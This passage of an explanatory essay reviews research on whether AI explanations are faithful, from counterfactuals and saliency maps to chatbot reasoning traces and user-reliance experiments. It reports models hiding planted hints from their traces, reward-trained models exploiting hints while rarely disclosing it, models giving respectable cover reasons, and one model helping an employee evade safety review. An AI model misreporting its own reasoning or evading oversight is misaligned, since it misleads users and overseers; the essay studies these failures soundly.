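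A lender could exploit this freedom. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would have accepted her if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. It would also have accepted her if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been a year older. The first explanation changes fewer details, but the second is a slightly smaller change by a standard measure of distance. A lender who wants to hide the role of gender could look at both explanations and then announce the measure that favours the second.

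Hinns and colleagues found that an outside auditor often could not detect such selection, even with full access to the procedure, because the variation among honestly chosen counterfactuals was already larger than the changes caused by cherry-picking. Each explanation the woman might receive would be true, but she could not tell what the lender had left out.

### Heat maps and the scrambling tests

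Explanations of image models are often heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the model's score. Guided Backprop discards negative signals as it calculates the gradient backwards through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM works from one of the network's last layers and marks broader regions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the results of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM.

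Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned parameters of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change too. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did, no matter how many layers the researchers randomized.

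Another test used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise wrong answers. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as a sensible explanation might. With integrated gradients, a person could still make out the bird in one picture after several of a network's layers had been scrambled, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed almost at once.

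Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and uses no trained model. Its pictures looked very much like some of the heat maps. A viewer who sees an outlined bird in a heat map may think the network relied on the bird, when the method has mostly traced the outlines in the photograph.

Some methods have done better in later tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the scrambling test depend on the pictures used. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a map of a trained network and a map of a scrambled one may both highlight that object, because there is little else to highlight. To avoid this problem, the researchers made pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct answer. Guided Backprop and the ordinary gradient both picked out the right object in these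 pictures and passed the test.

Researchers still use the original test to screen new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image model, whose maps passed because they changed greatly when the model's parameters were scrambled. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model. The gradient passed in 2018, but in Bilodeau and colleagues' image tests it did no better than guessing at which pixels would affect the output.

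### Does one explanation narrow down how the model works?

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked how much an after-the-fact explanation adds to what someone already knows from the score. The score narrows the possibilities to models that would have given this applicant that score, and the explanation rules out those that would have come with a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining models are simpler as a group, meaning less able to fit random noise.

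By this standard, Shapley values are not informative about decision trees of unrestricted depth, and gradients and counterfactuals are not informative about smooth models in general. These explanations become informative if the developer can also guarantee something about the model, for example that its trees are shallow or that its output never changes sharply. An explanation can also be informative if it holds for a whole region around the applicant.

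"Not informative" is a technical term here, and milder than it sounds. An applicant who learns that £45,000 would have been enough knows something definite about the model, even if the models compatible with that fact are as complex as before. The result matters more to an auditor who hopes to infer a model's general behaviour from explanations of single cases.

### What the methods guarantee, and where they have helped

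Shapley values have mathematical guarantees that many rival methods lack. They always add up to the gap between the person's score and the average. If a developer changes a model so that a factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that factor's Shapley value will not fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that, given a definition of a missing factor, only Shapley values have both properties and also assign zero to missing factors, among methods that add up contributions. Both LIME and SHAP recover how a model works if it multiplies each factor by a fixed number and adds up the results, but Günther and colleagues observe that such models need explaining the least.

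The best practical case for factor lists is that they help people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted posts about Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's lists included words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in about a fifth of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism, so the program was relying on an accidental pattern in the data. Its accuracy was only 57 per cent on a new set of web pages about the two subjects.

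They then showed LIME's lists to online workers with no training in machine learning and asked them to mark words the program should ignore. Three rounds of this took each chain of workers about 11 minutes in total, and the retrained programs did much better on the fresh pages. Testing on held-back posts had missed the fault because those posts contained the same accidental clue.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using wolf pictures that all had snow in them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing which patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, although there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures again without the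 highlighting, and snow is an unusually obvious fault.

These successes are compatible with the impossibility theorems because a developer looking for faults needs only a lead. If a list includes a suspicious word, she can delete the word, retrain the program and test it on new data. A false lead wastes some of her time. Attributions can also be used in a more formal check. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses them in a test for unfair treatment, and SHAP gave steadier results than LIME on artificial data.

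Using a clean list as evidence that a model has no fault is riskier. A factor with an attribution of zero can still change the outcome, as A did. Caraker and colleagues warn that a SHAP-based check for hidden discrimination can give the opposite result after retraining if a suspect factor is closely related to an innocent one. A developer can also design a model to produce a clean list. LIME and SHAP often test a model on altered inputs that look unlike any real person. Hinns and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model discriminated against real people but behaved differently on these inputs, so its explanations looked unbiased.

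## When a chatbot explains its answer, does it say how it got there?

Unlike LIME and SHAP, which are programs that examine a model from the outside, a chatbot can explain its own answers in ordinary sentences to anyone who asks. But it writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, one word or part of a word at a time, and its developers have trained it to produce text that people find helpful. The explanation can therefore sound right without describing how the chatbot reached its answer.

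### Explanations, traces and summaries

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two phone contracts is cheaper, then asks how it worked that out. The model writes its explanation after the fact, when the answer is already in the conversation, so the explanation can fit the answer whether or not it describes how the model got there.

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. This written work, called a reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words. The software feeds each word back into the network, so the trace is part of the input that produces the answer. Unlike an explanation written afterward, the trace can influence the answer, though it may not.

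The "thinking" that leading chatbots display is usually a summary of the trace. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text Claude returns is never the raw trace, and that many of its models omit even the summary by default. According to an earlier Anthropic guide, *Extended thinking*, a different model writes the summary. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing users only summaries. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage when it launched its first reasoning models in 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their own models on the traces.

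A summary can be wrong because the trace misdescribes the computation, or incomplete because it leaves out part of the trace. It can also be empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens, or pieces of words, on hidden reasoning, depending on the prompt. The summary was empty in half the cases with one prompt, in 20 per cent with another and in 7 per cent with the third. The researchers graded only the final answers because they considered the summaries too unreliable to score.

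In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, the software keeps the questions and answers from each step of a conversation but discards the hidden traces. If the phone customer's chatbot works this way, it no longer has the trace when she asks a follow-up question about how it compared the contracts. It has to reconstruct a method from her question and its own answer, as a person reading the conversation would.

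### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic used its tracing method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, added 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other found only the last digit, using a learned pattern that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

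When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, and it overlaps with what the model did, since both use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But Claude left out the rough estimate it had made and described a carrying step it hadn't done.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. If so, its explanation can differ from its method without any intention to deceive, and asking more politely or firmly is unlikely to get a more accurate explanation, because the model may have no access to the method it used.

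The researchers tested their interpretation of the network's activity by changing that activity. In a related task, they replaced the pattern for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, and the last digit of the model's answer changed from 5 to 8, as it should have if the model was using that pattern. Still, this is a single sum on a model that Anthropic has long since replaced.

The same work compared written reasoning on an easy problem and a hard one. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity matched the step it wrote down, taking the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When the prompt contained a hint about the final answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the hint gave the answer as 4, and Claude chose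 0.8 as an intermediate value because it led to 4.

### The planted-hint test

Researchers can look for this kind of backwards reasoning without examining a model's insides. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the trace mentions the hint.

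Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position for the real question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models' written reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

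Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two models trained to reason before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option. Another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system containing the answer. When Claude used a hint, it mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, averaged over all hint types, and R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. For the group that included the unauthorised-access hint, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

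Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its trace would disclose more in it. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test scenarios their traces mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. For example, a model asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer might see a hint pointing to fish and write a long argument for fish. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also make it disclose less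 about its conduct without reducing the conduct itself. OpenAI researchers reported this in March 2025, and Google reported it again in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

The basic test has weaknesses. Ordinary users rarely include answers in their questions, and a trace that doesn't mention the hint isn't always leaving out an influence. A model that gets a question wrong and then sees a hint pointing to the right answer may solve the problem on the second attempt without relying on the hint. Chen and colleagues note that their questions were easy enough to answer without a trace. On a harder problem, a model might be unable to use a hint without writing something about it.

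### Does the result hold for newer models?

Later tests found large differences between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with public parameters on 498 questions, using the six types of hint from the Anthropic study. When a model followed a hint, the share of its reasoning traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a recent DeepSeek model. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

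How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They did so least often when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer (35.5 per cent), and next least often when it was the user's opinion (53.9 per cent). Both are common in real conversations. Somebody who writes "I think it's the gearbox, but what do you reckon?" has unintentionally given the model a hint, and may take the model's agreement as independent confirmation.

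A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they recognise internally. A simpler explanation may be that answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For many of the newest commercial models, outside researchers can read only a summary of the reasoning trace, so they can't tell whether a hint missing from the summary was also missing from the trace.

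Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, reversed the test by putting the influence into the trace. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then began the trace with a sentence telling the model to avoid Einstein and let the model continue. With this kind of insertion, the expected name or item appeared in only 7 to 44 per cent of the lists, depending on the model and the reason in the inserted sentence, which shows that these traces influenced the answers.

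The researchers then asked the models why Einstein was missing. When the inserted reason was extreme (Einstein was human and the model hated humans), the models acknowledged it 1 to 18 per cent of the time. Otherwise they gave more respectable reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Developers train models not to write hateful things, which may explain much of this concealment. But when the inserted reason was milder, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, two of the three models acknowledged it only 14 and 35 per cent of the time, while the third, Qwen3-235B, acknowledged it 71 per cent of the time.

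The experiment separates whether a trace influences an answer from whether the model's later explanation mentions that influence. The explanation can leave it out, and a user who can't see the trace and asks "why?" gets only the explanation.

### Removing the steps

If a model relies on its written steps, deleting one should sometimes change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested this in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, using 16 models and up to six kinds of task, including maths problems, medical questions and film reviews. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed. They also gave the model each sentence alone to see whether it still produced the same answer.

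| Model | Answer changed after removing a step: film reviews | Answer changed after removing a step: maths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative when it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that matter individually. Kimi-K2.5's results on maths problems show why both conditions are needed. The model got 2 per cent of the problems right when it had to answer immediately and 96 per cent when it could write out its reasoning. The written reasoning clearly helped, even though deleting any one step hardly ever changed the answer.

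A low figure can also mean that the reasons were redundant. One film review contained the words "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 gave several reasons for calling it negative, each sufficient by itself. Removing one left the others, and the model could still read the review. When the researchers wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, three models with supposedly decorative reasoning changed their answers in 28 to 35 per cent of cases.

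High figures also call for caution. Deciding whether a review is positive or negative rarely takes long reasoning, but o4-mini changed its answer 88 per cent of the time when a sentence was removed from its reasoning and 91 per cent of the time when the sentences were only reordered. The altered text may have confused the model. OpenAI also shows only summaries of o4-mini's traces, so the researchers must have removed sentences from the reasoning in its visible response, not from the hidden trace.

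Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high scores to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful reasoning. One model in their own table casts doubt on this explanation. They list GPT-OSS-120B among the general-purpose models with decorative reasoning, but Young lists it as trained with reinforcement learning.

Asking for a fuller explanation made little difference. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but the chance that removing a step would change the answer rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 per cent. A user who doubts an answer and asks for more detail may get a longer explanation that is no more closely connected to the answer.

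### Is leaving something out the same as being wrong?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test treats every omission as a false account. A network does many things at once, and any readable description must leave most of them out. A trace that doesn't mention the hint may still report other factors that affected the answer.

They first ran the hint test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80 per cent of the traces unfaithful. They then tested the same traces in other ways. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of the settings, and in up to 60 per cent for one model. In another test, they altered a model's parameters to make it unlearn individual steps. For that same model, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that mattered.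 They also found that a hint could affect the answer through a trace without appearing in it, for example by changing which arguments the model wrote down.

This is a good argument against calling such traces worthless, but they can still be incomplete. For example, a loan officer whose boss wants her to refuse an applicant might go through the file, find some real weaknesses and base her refusal on them. Her written reasons would have affected the decision, but the applicant couldn't learn from them that the boss wanted a refusal.

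Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated many traces for each question and estimated the probability that at least one in a group of k would mention it. If each trace has the same probability p of doing so, that is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a professor's opinion as the hint, one model scored nearly 0.9 for groups of 16 traces, while the other two stayed below 0.5. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the shorter accounts were incomplete rather than false. But under this formula, large groups can score well even when few traces mention the hint. If each trace had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, whatever the question, the score for 16 traces would still be about 0.89. A user normally reads one trace, which would then leave out the hint 87 per cent of the time.

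Generating more traces hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares. The models could evidently follow these hints while almost never mentioning them, so a reader could not rely on extra attempts to reveal such influences.

### Can an explanation help predict the next answer?

A faithful explanation should help people predict what a model will do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model would read a description of a patient, decide whether the patient had heart disease and explain why. Other AI models then predicted its decision for a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

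The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, that would be a gain of 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30 per cent. Measured this way, the actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Accuracy itself rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Every model's explanations improved predictions on average, and so did traces when the researchers used them instead.

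Predictors still got most of this help when a model from a different company explained the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations delivered 35.9 per cent of the possible improvement and other models' explanations delivered 31.7 per cent. The difference appeared in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Models may also tend to mention the considerations they usually favour, which would help a predictor even if they didn't inspect their own workings.

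Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed that explanation would have predicted that it would also continue straight when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it chose to swerve.

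Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where they delivered 6 per cent of the possible improvement, and most useful for predicting diabetes, where they delivered 43 per cent. Every task had only two possible answers, and the predictors were AI models, so the results don't show how the explanations would affect a person's judgement.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model may give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice, so a single mismatch in a test like this doesn't prove much. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and found that randomness explained some of the failed predictions, but not most.

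### Behaviour that nobody planted

Hints are easy to study because the researcher knows the cause in advance. Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes that nobody had planted, like the misleading variable names that made a model misread a piece of code. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each. An AI investigator picked out unexpected behaviour, then made 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find what caused it.

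In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. The prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and when the investigator changed "hooked on" to "love", the story remained a comedy. In another, an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold" caused a model to help an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight. The model's developer or operator might well have considered that instruction harmless.

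The researchers turned these experiments into statements that a given edit would change the behaviour. A statement counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false statements were hard to spot because the investigator had thought each one promising enough to test.

Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the statements after reading the conversation, with or without one of three tools that read a model's internal activity. One tool answers questions about that activity, another describes it in sentences, and the third breaks it down into labelled concepts. None of the tools improved predictions about either of the two models studied, whether the predictor was Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

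The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the predictor or missed the relevant fact often enough to cancel out the gains. When an edit changed the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Similar tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret and the tool revealed a concept that appeared nowhere in the prompt. In ordinary use, the cause is often in the prompt, among many other things that had no effect. A tool that lists what the model represents internally doesn't show which of them affected the behaviour.

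Training worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new cases, including conversations from a source not used in training. They also got better at recognising when a planted hint had changed their answer, although the training had not targeted hints. Their scores on the new cases were within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's, a much stronger model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

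Training models to write full explanations had mixed results. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to a hint rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model's did not improve. On other behaviour, the new explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Users normally ask for explanations, which require the model to find the cause itself, whereas a yes-or-no question names a possible cause for it to consider.

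The models' accurate predictions also didn't show that they could observe their own workings, because a different model trained on the same information about the first one predicted its behaviour equally well. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, since their outside models had received no such training. A model may start out slightly better at predicting its own behaviour, but another model can catch up by training on examples of that behaviour.

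The study has several limits. Anyone who can run a model can make the edit and see the result, so predicting it is useful mainly as practice for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had detected a test. The researchers kept only behaviour with a clear cause that they could reproduce, and they can't say how accurate a perfect predictor would be. All three tools read a model's activity without changing it, so methods that intervene in the network or examine its parameters might do better. Most of the models ran without reasoning traces. In a smaller set of runs on reasoning models, the tools again didn't help, and the investigator found behaviour whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible trace.

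### Papers that depend on written reasoning

Researchers who build AI systems often treat written reasoning as a reliable account anyway. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought, the usual technical name for written reasoning. The papers dated from April 2024 to June 2025. They had GPT-4o read extracts from each paper and sort it into one of five levels, from no claim about understanding the model to a claim that the model's visible reasoning makes it safe enough to use.

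In 217 of the papers (21.7 per cent), a central claim depended on the assumption that the written reasoning reflected what the model had computed. In most of these, the assumption was part of the method, as when researchers diagnosed a model's mistakes by reading its steps. In about 3 per cent of all the papers, it supported a claim about safety or human oversight. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, and in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, at 14 of 37.

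GPT-4o may have misclassified some papers, and the numbers for individual fields are small. A paper can also be right to rely on written reasoning, particularly if the model can't do the task without it. But a medical team that uses its model's written steps to diagnose errors needs to test whether those steps affected the answers. Turpin and colleagues published their results before any of the 1,000 papers appeared.

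## Do explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong?

An explanation that misdescribes how a chatbot reached its answer can still be useful if it helps the reader notice that the answer is wrong. To test whether explanations do this, researchers show people a mix of correct and wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and record which ones they accept. Each judgement has one of four results, because people can accept or reject an output that is either correct or wrong.

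| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers have to measure both how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. A person can score perfectly on one of these measures by accepting or rejecting every output, without judging any of them. An explanation helps people spot errors only if it widens the gap between the two rates.

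When people do better after seeing an AI's advice and its explanation, the advice alone may account for the whole improvement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore describes a study that shows participants the advice and the explanation at separate stages. Other researchers compare people who see an explanation with people who see only the advice.

### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

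Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates online for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* and gave each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem, since anyone who could solve it wouldn't need the explanation. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

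Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only R1's answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by a different model. The other two groups saw after-the-fact explanations by DeepSeek V3, which received the problem and R1's answer. In the one-sided version, the researchers told V3 to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. In the two-sided version, V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong. For an integral that R1 had correctly worked out as π²/4 − 2, the reasons against included a warning that a sign error in one step would give π²/4 + 2, another of the options.

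| What the group saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

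(The overall figures come from a separate table in the paper and differ by about a point from what the other columns imply.)

According to the paper's abstract, traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and only two-sided explanations help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The results are less clear-cut. The one-sided group accepted more wrong answers than the group that saw only answers, but by just 4 percentage points, and the trace group accepted about as many. All four groups with explanations had a wider gap between accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones than the group without, and the trace group's overall accuracy was the same as the two-sided group's.

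Palod and colleagues calculated misplaced trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The group that saw only answers had the highest share of the five, at 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3 per cent. The share was 43.9 per cent with a one-sided explanation, 41.9 per cent with a trace and 40.9 per cent with a two-sided explanation. The researchers nevertheless report in their introduction that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased misplaced trust. They attribute the answer-only group's high figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. That is probably right, but it also means that the explanations gave the other groups some basis for judging.

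The differences are too small to support firm conclusions. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2 and 46.9 per cent is about seven judgements. If two-sided explanations had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about three times in ten, and probably more often, because each person contributed four of the judgements. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 60 per cent to about 75 per cent with a trace or a one-sided explanation. That increase is about twice as large, so it is more believable.

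In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had small groups check factual claims using retrieved passages, a one-sided explanation, or contrasting explanations for and against the claim. People who read contrasting explanations were less confident in both their wrong and their correct judgements than people who read passages, so their doubt didn't help them tell which answers to reject.

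After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5 per cent of the traces. Yet V3 wrote the one-sided explanations to defend R1's answers without having seen R1's work. The traces came from R1 itself, although such traces are often unfaithful.

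People accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful, but they judged correctly more often when they found it unhelpful (67 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent). R1 may have written more confusing traces for problems it got wrong, in which case confusion was a good reason to doubt the answer. A tidy explanation from another model would remove that clue.

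### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 308 American adults and easier material. Participants read a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta before answering each factual question, which had two possible answers. For example, they had to decide whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

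| Theta's response contained | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers than correct ones. Adding an explanation made them accept more of both. Adding sources made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, but most of the reduction in accepted wrong answers disappeared when an explanation accompanied the sources.

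Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta was wrong and gave only its answer, people were likely to ask a follow-up question in 65 per cent of responses. When it also gave an explanation, that fell to 28 per cent, and people's average confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale.

Some of the explanations contradicted the answers they supported. One supported a yes to the question about Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions deliberately, and they appeared in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may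 have differed from the rest in other ways. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises research with a similar result. People are more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflict, while two misleading explanations that agree can deceive them even more.

The result for sources depends on a minority of participants, because 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still got the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users of an actual chatbot can't assume.

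In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, took its explanations as more or less faithful accounts of how it had found its answers. The 16 participants clicked on sources far more often than those in the online experiment, possibly because a researcher was watching.

### More words, more confidence

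Length alone can make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated the chance that a language model's answer was correct. Some answers came with an explanation of about 100 words, some with one of about 25, and some with only a statement of the model's confidence. People were more confident that an answer was right when the text was longer.

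The researchers measured how well people could tell correct answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a person gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. People scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence. This difference is too small to show that the long explanations did harm, but they evidently didn't help either.

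Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned phrases such as "I am sure" regardless of the model's confidence. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6. The probabilities the models calculated for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models contained information about their likely errors that was missing from their explanations. All three models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but nothing in the result suggests that people have become better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

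People's own knowledge was little help. When participants replaced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with their own, their answer was right 33 per cent of the time and the model's was right 39 per cent of the time.

People's confidence also rose more than their accuracy when they used explanations to predict a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

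### When the AI is usually right

A chatbot that gets half its answers wrong is convenient for an experiment but unlike most systems people use. This affects which explanation looks best. If an AI is correct with probability p, the share of decisions a person gets right is

p × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the AI, Theta, was right half the time, and people did slightly better with sources alone (52.6 per cent) than with sources and an explanation (51.5 per cent). If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have got 69 per cent right with sources alone and 74 per cent with both. Accepting every answer would have given them 90 per cent. When an AI is usually right, an explanation that merely makes people more trusting can therefore improve their decisions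 overall while making them worse at catching its errors.

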